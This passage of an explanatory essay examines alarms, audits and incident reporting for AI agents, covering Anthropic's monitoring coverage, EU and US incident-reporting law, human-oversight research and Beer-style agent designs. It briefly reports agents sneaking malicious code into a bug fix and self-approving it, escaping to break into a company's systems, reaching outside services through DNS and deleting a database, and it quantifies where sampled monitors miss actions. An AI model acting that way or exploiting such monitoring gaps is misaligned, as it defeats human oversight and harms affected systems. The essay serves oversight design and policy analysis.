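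In another case that summer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access with their usual safeguards off. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, ten runs led to action against real targets. In the most serious, an agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to approve its own change. This took a series of steps, so a monitor given the limits of the exercise would have had several chances to stop it.

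### Checks before and after the action

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It relied largely on the test environment to contain the models. In August it paused cybersecurity tests and added a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect attempts to probe or escape the environment and unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags a command, it stops the command from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

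This order works well on a computer because a command that never runs leaves the system unchanged. Ending the whole task is riskier if the agent is halfway through a job on live data. If it had removed an old table but not yet filled the new one, users would have neither, so the agent should work in a way that lets the database undo unfinished changes.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use. Anthropic's announcement of the two models describes a gentler fallback for Fable 5, in which safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. These safeguards don't need to establish whether a request comes from a criminal or from an engineer testing her own network, because an innocent customer still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. A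 false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if the request were refused, so Anthropic can make the trigger more sensitive.

Rerouting limits what a model knows how to do, which makes sense against hacking and weapons. It would not have helped Lemkin, since a weaker model with the same permissions can delete a database just as quickly. Limiting permissions, or requiring a person to confirm any action that is hard to reverse, would suit that case better. Chatterjee recommends such confirmation for actions with serious consequences, which would let the agent do most of its work alone.

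Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats these blocking measures separately from "asynchronous monitoring", in which software reads the records later. The commentary gives the following coverage for the company's internal use of its models.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written-out reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
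| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If the monitor picks tool calls independently, the fuller check has a one in four chance of covering any single destructive command from a common coding scaffold. If an agent makes ten such calls, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is 94%. Sampling can therefore detect repeated behavior reasonably well, but it is likely to miss a single deletion. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, an agent would have to make nearly 350 calls before the monitor had an even chance of reading one. The commentary reports that the summer's cybersecurity incidents all occurred in traffic that Anthropic checked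 at this rate.

A second stage filters out likely false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers, who read them by hand. The researchers have time to think about each case, so the greater danger is probably that the filter discards a real problem. Human reviewers at Anthropic made the same mistake when they dismissed some of their monitors' correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use too long. Reading a random sample of the discarded cases each week would show how often the filter discards real problems.

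By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection, as the employee on the cluster had done.

Responding to an alarm can take longer than raising it. OpenAI published the timing of one case, in which an agent had used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to a passage quoted in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026).

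The reviewer may have had a good reason to let the run continue, such as wanting to see what the agent would do next. But pausing it would have stopped the activity and preserved the evidence, while leaving some computers idle. An escalation clock like Beer's could have paused the run automatically if nobody had made a decision within, say, ten minutes. Chatterjee recommends drills that measure how long it takes to stop a misbehaving agent, and this case is a reason to time the human decision as well as the software.

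Anthropic's longest failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the traffic of outside contractors who help train its models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of their warnings, so there was no list of missed cases from which anyone could have noticed the problem.

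Anthropic later used another model to search the stored conversations. Excluding deliberate tests, the search flagged 62 conversations, and the company found no worrying misuse among them. The search was possible only because the conversations had survived. But the company could have found the gap in the classifier's coverage on the first day by testing every route people use to reach the models with a harmless request that should trigger the classifier.

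### METR's review

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that don't behave as their developers intend) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating as a precaution.

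METR published an outside review of this part of the risk report on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

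The agreement therefore offers only limited reassurance. Limited capabilities protect against a badly behaved model only until a more capable one arrives, and Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model, Model 2, that is more capable than Mythos 5. If METR is right, the company's safeguards will have to improve at least as fast as its models for the risk to stay low.

Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples withheld from the published version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding such details, since a published list of gaps would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. But someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and only a person with access to both versions could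 point this out.

METR disclosed that its review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the internal report. It also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Relying on a single document seems the more serious limit, since an audit in Beer's sense examines operations directly. Jurkovic and colleagues could test Anthropic's argument but could not draw their own sample of transcripts to see what the monitors had missed.

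Even so, reviewers can find errors by reading a company's argument carefully. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research. It found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small to show much. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

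METR got much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for much of the rest.

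Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR of the summer's hacking incidents, and in August it was gathering the transcripts for METR. Auditors with the transcripts can check what the agents did without relying on Anthropic's summary or on anything the agents wrote afterwards.

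## What AI law requires of alarms, logs and incident reports

Anthropic had no record of the command that deleted jobs on its computing cluster, because it was not logging AI use by the employee involved. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, along with human oversight, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage (ranking patients by urgency). Annex I lists products, such as medical devices and lifts, whose AI safety components can be high-risk. Cars and aircraft come under separate EU rules, and an agent that writes business software, like Replit's, is not on the list, so the high-risk duties would not have covered most of the failures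 described so far. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, so a hospital that buys triage software is a deployer.

### The duties as one control design

| Duty | What it requires | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Article 12) | The system can record events automatically throughout its life. | Audit |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The people in charge can understand the system, override it and stop it. | Alarm |
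| Deployer's duties (Article 26) | Trained staff monitor the system. | Alarm |
| | The deployer suspends the system if it may be dangerous, and tells the provider and the national authority. | Alarm, and link to the audit |
| | The deployer keeps the logs for at least six months. | Audit |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs in use. | Audit |
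| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | The provider reports to the national authority within 15 days at most, investigates and makes corrections. | Link from alarm to audit |

Article 14 requires a "stop" button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state, but it does not expressly require a signal for when to press it. The person in charge must be able to detect anomalies. A provider might try to meet that requirement with a screen like Knight Capital's, which showed the firm's positions but not the limits on them.

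Article 12 also lets the provider decide most of what a log contains. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the log must include the input behind each match. If a triage log held only the time and the ranking, an investigator could not rerun the case. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, since Anthropic found its January hacking incident about seven months later.

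Under Article 72, the provider examines its own product, partly with data from its customers. This is weaker than the direct inspection Beer had in mind, but government inspectors can go further. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets the Commission's AI Office enter premises, copy records, order access to a system and appoint outside auditors. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems built into the largest online platforms. National authorities, which supervise most other systems, can already make unannounced inspections under older product-safety rules.

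### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed Articles 12, 14 and 26 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, so formally they have applied since August. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define that class have been postponed, so the two articles probably have little effect until those rules apply.

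If a provider sells the first copy of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that design without meeting the new duties, unless it changes the design significantly. However, older systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares hospitals from having to replace working software immediately, but it also gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements, including some that would make their systems safer.

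The regulation did not postpone duties that already applied to general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe. Developers of the most powerful of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI told the office about its models' escape in July 2026, when they broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report of that incident but may not require one for future incidents.

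*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. A report can start an audit in this way, but so far the Commission is relying on the companies' own answers. The newsletter also summarises an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify such answers.

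### A death in the waiting room

Suppose a hospital buys triage software whose design is new enough for the EU AI Act to apply in full. In September 2028, the software ranks a man with an unusual heart attack as low priority. *Article 73* of the Act sets most of the deadlines that follow, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adds the 24-hour limits.

| Date | Event or deadline |
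|---|---|
| Monday 4 September, 2:10 a.m. | The software ranks the man in under a second. A nurse could override the ranking but accepts it. |
| 4:40 a.m. | He dies in the waiting room. |
| Thursday 7 September | A doctor reviewing the death suspects the software. The hospital must suspend its use. |
| Friday 8 September | Last day for the hospital to tell the provider. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the hospital takes over its reporting duties. |
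| Monday 18 September | Last day for the provider's report, ten days after it learned of the death. The report may be incomplete. |
| Monday 25 September | Last day for the authority to take appropriate measures, if the report arrived on the 18th. |
| 4 March 2029 | The hospital may delete that night's logs, unless another law requires it to keep them. |

If the man had survived with serious harm, the provider would have had 15 days to report. It would have had only two days if the software had caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These are maximums, but the Act requires the hospital and the provider to act immediately.

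Waiting until the outer limits would be far too slow to protect other patients. Suppose 50 hospitals use the software, each assesses 200 patients a day, and the software makes this mistake once in 2,000 patients. It would make five mistakes a day across all the hospitals, or about 105 by 25 September. The first hospital's decision to suspend the software would prevent only about two of these mistakes. If the provider warned every hospital on 8 September, the total would be about 20. However, Article 20 requires a provider to correct, disable or recall a system at once if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. The number of mistakes therefore depends heavily on how quickly the provider accepts that the system breaks them.

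The same figures show why monitoring after sale is useful. One hospital would see this mistake about once in ten days and could easily put it down to bad luck, whereas the provider could find 50 cases in the same period. To find them, the provider would need hospitals to report what illness each patient turned out to have. The Commission could include this point in the guidance on monitoring plans that it must publish by 2 September 2027.

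Repairing the software too quickly might destroy the evidence. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Suspending the software protects the patients and preserves the evidence.

The provider might also argue that the nurse caused the death by not overriding the ranking. The European Commission lists a nearly identical case as an example of indirect harm that providers must report, but its draft excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors" by users. Accepting a wrong ranking should not count as unexpected, because Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

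Triage software will often be a medical device too. The hospital's supplier would then report the death under the EU's medical-device rules, which also allow ten days. The AI Act would require a separate report only for a breach of fundamental rights, for example if the software regularly gave women with heart attacks too low a priority.

If the nurse had overridden the ranking and the man had lived, Article 73 would not have required a report, because it covers only events that lead to harm. The nuclear rules are broader, and Davis-Besse's owner reported its stuck valve although the core was undamaged. A hospital that concludes from a near miss that its software is dangerous must still suspend it and tell the provider and the authority. But staff who have just caught an error may well feel that the system worked, and so not reach that conclusion.

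### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that they must report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but they would not have to report an ordinary triage error.

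The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research service. The 24-hour notice serves as an alarm because it goes to someone who may be able to limit the harm, while the 15-day report supports later inquiry.

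Twenty-four hours is a long time to allow for reporting an immediate danger to someone's life, since an American nuclear plant must report an emergency within an hour. The 24-hour duty also starts only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A model that escapes without injuring anyone does not meet the law's definition of loss of control, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified only under the clause on deception. According to the bill's text, published by Sidley, the law partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the developers write those assessments themselves.

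New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, the report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Three days seems enough, since the developer does not have to explain the cause. California's report is about as short, so its extra 12 days serve little purpose.

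### Can a person with a stop button notice in time?

The triage software ranked the man in under a second, so no report could have helped him. Only the nurse could have helped, but research on people who supervise machines gives little reason to rely on her to do so.

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed about one in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. When that system was consistently reliable, the volunteers became much worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes. A nurse in an emergency department always has other work too, unlike the volunteers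 who noticed the failures well because they had no other tasks.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting a machine's wrong answers. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Triage is similar in that a trained person checks a plausible answer from a machine that is usually right, though the tasks differ.

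Even careful staff may not check every result properly. If the software is wrong once in 2,000 patients and a proper check takes three minutes, staff must spend 100 hours to find one mistake. Few hospitals could spare that time, and one that could would have little use for the software. People who rarely do a job by hand also lose the skill they need to take it over, as the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983.

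A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what can happen when a person has the means to stop a machine but gets no alarm. An Uber test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops, and relied on the operator to intervene. The system was not designed to alert the operator, who had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

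People sometimes rescue a failing system. The crew at Davis-Besse worked out that their valve was stuck, and the Lion Air crew landed safely on the flight before the crash. But both crews had several minutes and plenty of signs that something was wrong, whereas a wrong triage ranking looks like any other ranking until the patient gets worse.

A hospital can measure how well its staff catch errors. Airports test X-ray screeners by adding fake images of weapons to scans of real bags, and a hospital could add invented patients with wrong rankings and count how many the nurses catch. Article 26 requires the people in charge of oversight to have competence, training and authority, but it does not require evidence that they notice errors.

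### The case for slow reports

In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission says incident reports are meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. It does not present them as a way to stop an accident in progress. An analysis for the California State Assembly likewise describes SB 53's reports as a way to have severe events "tracked and addressed in a timely manner".

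This is a good answer to the complaint that reports take days. A deadline of a few minutes would mostly produce guesses. The provider's report comes too late to save the man in the waiting room, but it can protect patients at the other 49 hospitals, and it creates a dated account that the provider cannot easily change later.

The answer does not extend to human oversight, because under Article 14 oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks while the system is in use. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He argued that such rules make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame to front-line staff. In the triage case, the nurse would be the obvious person to blame, although the provider and the hospital set up a job that few people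 could do reliably.

Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, though he did not propose removing people from these decisions. Article 14 partly meets this demand by requiring providers to design for oversight. The technical standards that Europe is still writing could meet the rest by requiring a provider to test its triage software with working nurses and publish the share of wrong rankings the nurses caught.

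## AI agents designed on Beer's model

Some engineers have tried to build alarms and audits into AI systems, and a few of them use Stafford Beer's viable system model as a guide. One of the most fully described examples is Strix, an agent that Tim Kellogg built on Anthropic's Claude and wrote about in January 2026. Strix posts on the social network Bluesky, keeps a list of priorities, and runs experiments at night on how language models fall into repetitive behaviour.

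Kellogg explains in *Viable Systems* that he didn't know what he was doing when he built Strix and came across Beer's model only later. His account therefore mostly applies Beer's terms to an agent that already worked.

### The five systems in Strix

A language model keeps no memory between runs, so Strix's scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, loads short texts called memory blocks each time. They describe the agent's character, values and way of communicating, and Strix can edit them. The table combines Kellogg's post with tkellogg's *VSM*, a set of notes written in the first person, as the agent.

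| Function in Beer's model | What performs it in Strix |
|---|---|
| System 1, the work itself | Running the model, using tools and sending messages |
| System 2, coordination | A lock that lets only one run proceed at a time, and Git, a program that records every saved change to a set of files |
| System 3, managing the present | A list of at most three priorities for the day, and a subscription that caps the cost |
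| System 4, looking outward and ahead | Scans of Bluesky and of new research |
| System 5, identity and purpose | The memory blocks |

One language model takes part in all five functions, which Beer's model allows. The fit is loose in places. Kellogg's second agent, Lumen, writes software at his workplace and keeps a queue of its own tasks. He puts the queue under System 2 but says it could also be System 3.

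### How the pain signals reach the agent

Beer's algedonic signals, the special messages of pain or pleasure that break through the normal levels of management, are the model for Strix's warnings. The notes list four events that count as pain:

- A tool call fails.
- Strix finishes a turn without saving its changes in Git.
- A measure of repetitiveness crosses a threshold. One such measure, the Vendi Score, estimates how many different items a collection really contains, so ten copies of one message score 1 and ten unrelated messages score 10.
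- Strix's behaviour drifts away from the values in its memory blocks.

Hooks can deliver these warnings. A hook is a program that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's loop, and Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running agents, lets users add their own. The check for unsaved changes works like this:

1. Strix edits a file, and the model's output marks the turn as finished.
2. A script called audit_commits.py starts automatically.
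3. The script checks Git for changes that Strix has not saved.
4. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the text the model receives, and Strix can then save them.

The script runs even if the model's output doesn't mention saving, so it is more dependable than an instruction to "always save your work". But the warning is only more text, and the model may not act on it.

Whenever Strix sends a message, a second AI agent checks for drift by looking for unwanted habits, such as asking idle questions to prolong a conversation. If this sub-agent finds one, it sends Strix a note, and Strix may respond by editing its memory blocks. Because the check runs after the message is sent, it can improve only later messages.

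Strix also has a pleasure signal, which Kellogg calls "synthetic dopamine". Strix records its successes in a file, and the scaffold shows Strix the last seven days of entries. Some entries are based on outside evidence, such as replies on Bluesky, but Strix chooses what to record. An agent that logged easy successes would get the same encouragement as one that logged hard ones.

### Must an alarm be fast?

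On 5 January Kellogg added a rule to the notes that pain signals must be fast, because they correct what the agent is doing now. The rule leaves root-cause analysis and other retrospective analysis to System 3*, Beer's audit function.

An algedonic signal breaks through levels, and Beer did not define either channel by its speed. In Chile, the signal came only after the plant's manager had received an ordinary warning and the time allowed before escalation had run out. Strix's warning about unsaved changes resembles that ordinary warning, because it goes to whoever is doing the work. To make it algedonic in Beer's sense, Kellogg could have the scaffold message him if Strix left the changes unsaved for, say, three turns. In Wikipedia's definition, which Tetradian's *Pervasives and the VSM algedonic link* (2015) quotes, the alert also moves up through levels, "typically after a timeout".

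Kellogg describes a bypass from System 1 to System 5. In Strix, however, the same model reads both the warning and the memory blocks, so there is no chain of managers to bypass. The repetitiveness measure better fits Beer's broader use of "algedonic", since a falling Vendi Score signals trouble without showing its cause.

The other half of the rule is also narrower than Beer's text, since a System 3* inspection need not follow a failure. An engineer who opens a running agent's session at random and compares its claims with its files is carrying out such an inspection. In 1989 Beer suggested a separate team for failures, made up of "organizational pathologists" who would rush to a dying organisation like a lifeboat crew, try to revive it and, if that failed, carry out a post-mortem at once. He wanted them to be quick because he had often seen people rewrite the history of a failure "with breathtaking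 speed".

Kellogg's rule is still right that an alarm should not wait for a diagnosis. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds would run 30 more during a five-minute analysis. The rule also keeps a team from assuming that a thorough report on last week's failure will protect them from a failure today.

The notes do not follow the rule consistently. They also describe Strix's regular scans as an algedonic channel. But Strix runs these scans only every two hours, so a problem that arose at a random moment would wait an hour on average for the next one.

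### One tool, several labels

Authors who use Beer's terms disagree about where common safety tools belong. In tkellogg's notes, the safety filters on AI models are System 3*, "whether designers know it or not". This classification has some basis, because a filter sits outside the model and does not rely on the model's account of itself. But the notes also describe System 3* as sporadic and unpredictable, whereas a filter usually checks every message. A filter also returns little more than a yes or a no, while Beer's inspector looks at a few places in great detail.

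Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, count incident reports, red-teaming, security thresholds and kill switches as attempts to create algedonic channels. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is occasional and detailed, so it looks much more like an audit than an alarm. An incident report may take 15 days. Fletcher and Khan reason that these tools keep news of danger from getting buried in routine reports. On that view, even a slow report can be algedonic if it bypasses a company's managers and reaches a regulator. They define an algedonic channel by this bypass, whereas Kellogg defines it by speed.

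*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a scheme for governing companies' AI agents, presents a third version of the algedonic channel. It describes the channel as a severity signal that reaches the accountable authority "without filtering". Beer wanted the signal to skip the hierarchy, but only after a filter had held back the trivial messages.

Beer expected arguments of this kind. In the preface to *Brain of the Firm*, he recalled that his three-year-old son had found two copper coins and announced, "these sixpences are half-pennies". Beer thought the names did not matter as long as they both knew what the coins would buy. For a safety tool, the equivalent questions are how often it runs, how much detail it carries, whom it reaches and what it triggers.

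| Tool | How often it runs | Detail | Whom it reaches | What it triggers | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strix's check for unsaved changes | Every turn | One fact | Strix | A save, if Strix acts | Local correction |
| Safety filter | Every message | Yes or no | The software that delivers the message | A block | Automatic cut-off |
| Filter that also pages a person | Every message | Yes or no, with the message | Someone who can stop the agent | A block, then a decision | Alarm |
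| Red-teaming | Now and then | Whole transcripts | The developer | Repairs | Audit |
| Incident report | After an event | A short account | A regulator | An inquiry | Link from alarm to audit |
| Kill switch | When someone uses it | None | The machine | A stop | Fallback action |

The answers depend on how an organisation sets up the tool. If a company ran its filter on one conversation in a hundred and had someone read each of those in full, it would be using the same software to carry out an audit.

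Sorting tools this way also exposes gaps. The notes do not mention a pain signal that goes to Kellogg, so if Strix ignores a warning, he may not hear of it. The engineer Philipp Enderle describes a similar design, ViableOS, in *Your Multi-Agent Framework Handles Operations. What About the Other Five?* In ViableOS, any agent can send an emergency signal to the System 5 agent, and the signal passes to a human after 15 minutes. An agent also has 30 minutes to acknowledge an ordinary instruction and 48 hours to carry it out and supply evidence, or the matter moves up a level. Enderle added these limits because an instruction can drop out of the text a model receives during a long job.

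### Can an agent audit itself?

Agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable, so both of Kellogg's agents can search a log of events when someone asks what they did. He calls logs the most valuable resource for finding faults, because a memory block may describe an agent as honest while the log shows whether it was. Searching a log is better than answering from the conversation alone, but when Strix investigates its own actions, the same model selects and interprets the log entries.

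*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) presents a protocol that grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. Ghanem and Al-Bander first published the protocol in September and revised it after outside criticism.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
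| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote the account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the same model version | The operator or the provider, which keeps the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the organisation pays | At most a cloud host | A provider that invents a record before signing it |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor, with a right of access | No AI model, and fixed rules settle the key checks where possible | Someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

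The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because anyone seeking an undeserved good report only has to defeat the weakest safeguard. If an organisation will not disclose which models and tools it uses, the second grade cannot exceed 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander work through an example of an agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags any mismatch. If the agent writes its own monthly report, all three grades are 0. If the internal audit team repeats the checks with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs, the grades are 1, 0 and 1, and the overall grade is still 0.

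The arithmetic behind the second scale shows why a second agent may add little. Suppose the first agent misses 100 of 1,000 faults. If 90 of those misses come from a weakness both agents share, such as falling for the same hidden instruction in a supplier's note, the second agent misses those 90 too but catches nearly all of the other ten. If the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, the audit reveals about six of the 100 missed faults.

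Neither agent can detect an operator who rewrites the logs, since both read the rewritten version. Signed logs and an outside witness would reveal the change.

In the best of the three arrangements, an outside firm uses another company's model, matches the invoices using fixed rules, and works from records signed by secure hardware. This arrangement gets grades of 2, 3 and 3, and an overall grade of 2. To reach an overall 3, someone else would have to appoint and pay the firm.

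Using a different company's model helps less than we might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander rely on a test of nine AI judges from seven model families, which together carried only about as much information as two independent judges. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation *ρ*, a panel of *n* judges is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. For nine judges to be equivalent to two, *ρ* must be about 0.44, and at that level even a thousand judges would be equivalent to only 2.3. With this estimate, a second agent from another company would catch about 51 of the 100 missed faults, compared with ten for one from the same model family.

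The benefit of a larger panel is less certain. Taiko Toeda, who reran the calculations, pointed out that models may miss the same faults because those faults are hard, rather than because the models share a weakness. An extra reviewer sometimes catches a hard fault, but can't catch one that every reviewer misses because of a shared weakness. With the same correlation between pairs of reviewers, all nine members of a panel would miss about 46 faults in 1,000 if the cause were a shared weakness, but only about 9 in 1,000 if it were difficulty. Ghanem and Al-Bander accepted the point.

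They also say that they chose their main figures instead of measuring them. Under other plausible choices, the same-family audit would find between 2 and 16 of the 100 missed faults. The single overall grade can mislead too. In their calculations, an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 has a lower overall grade than an outside audit with 2, 2 and 2, but does better against the hardest type of fault, so a buyer should ask for all three grades.

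A genuine record can also be incomplete. One company that applied the protocol to its own records found 74 web pages where its software had stopped reading at its size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signature on such a record proves that nobody altered it, but does not show what the rest of the page contained. Ghanem and Al-Bander now ask auditors to state what each important record covers.

On these scales, Strix's checks on itself get an overall grade of 0 because Strix and its operator control them, but the checks differ in quality. The script that looks for unsaved changes gets its answer from Git, so it cannot share the model's blind spots. The sub-agent that looks for bad habits may well share them if it runs on the same model. ViableOS specifies an auditor from a different model provider that can read the other agents' work but not change it. This is a clear improvement, but its overall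 grade would probably be 1 at best, since the same owner sets up the auditor and the agents it audits. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts had a weakness similar to Strix's, because it used Claude to review Claude's own work.

An agent's checks of its own work are useful, but they can't replace an outside audit. Where possible, the auditor should start with checks that need no AI model, such as comparing the files with what the agent claimed to have changed.

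### How little anyone has measured

Kellogg reports that his agents can work for days on hard problems, that Lumen finishes whole software projects, and that Lumen became useful only once he gave it a set of values. These are one builder's impressions of two agents, without a comparison. He also says he has struggled to develop algedonic signals in Strix and had not yet tried them in Lumen. In his shorter *VSM* page, Kellogg drops sensitivity to such signals from his criteria for a viable agent because, he says, even tiny models respond to feedback.

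When Enderle described ViableOS, it could produce the configuration for a group of agents, but the software to run them and enforce the time limits did not exist yet. Its 245 passing tests covered the program that writes the configuration. Enderle planned to try the design at his own small healthcare software company and publish the results.

Telukunta and colleagues classified 82% of documented agent failures as involving more than one level, such as a single agent and the people supervising it. They also placed all 35 of the public deployments they scored in the lowest band of their own maturity scale. These results may be evidence that companies govern agents badly, but they do not show that agents built on Beer's model fail less often.

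Names borrowed from biology or management can also make a design look more complete than it is. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a different agent system with 25 modules named after mental functions. In 18 of them, the module's computed value never reached the system's output, and none of the other seven affected what the system did next. One module, a "dopamine system", computed a reward value that the rest of the program discarded. They used AI agents for the first inspection but required every verdict to cite line numbers in the code so that other people could check it. They also repaired the planning module, which raised its success rate from 2.8% to 100%.

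That audit covered one system and part of another, so it is not evidence against Strix. Kellogg could apply its main question to his own agent by testing whether each pain signal changes what Strix does. He could give Strix the same 200 tasks, with the check for unsaved changes switched on for a randomly chosen half. If 20 of the 100 runs without the check ended with unsaved work, and only five of the 100 with it, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

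Even that result would support the hook more than it would support Beer's model, because programmers used automatic checks on their files long before they had AI agents. A test of the model would have to compare Strix with an equally capable agent that had the same tools and warnings but lacked one of the five functions, and count how often each ran into problems.

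## Which tasks belong to the alarm and which to the audit

Past failures give some evidence of where alarms and audits break down. The table compares eight cases.

| Case | What raised the alarm | What acted | Time available | What the audit found | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1971–73 | A statistical filter and telex messages | Plant managers and officials | Days | Nothing, since nobody checked the figures against the machines | The audit was missing and the alarm was slow |
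| Three Mile Island, 1979 | More than 100 alarms | Automatic pumps, which operators cut back | About 100 minutes | Engineers had described the error 13 months earlier | The alarm, and the link from audit to action |
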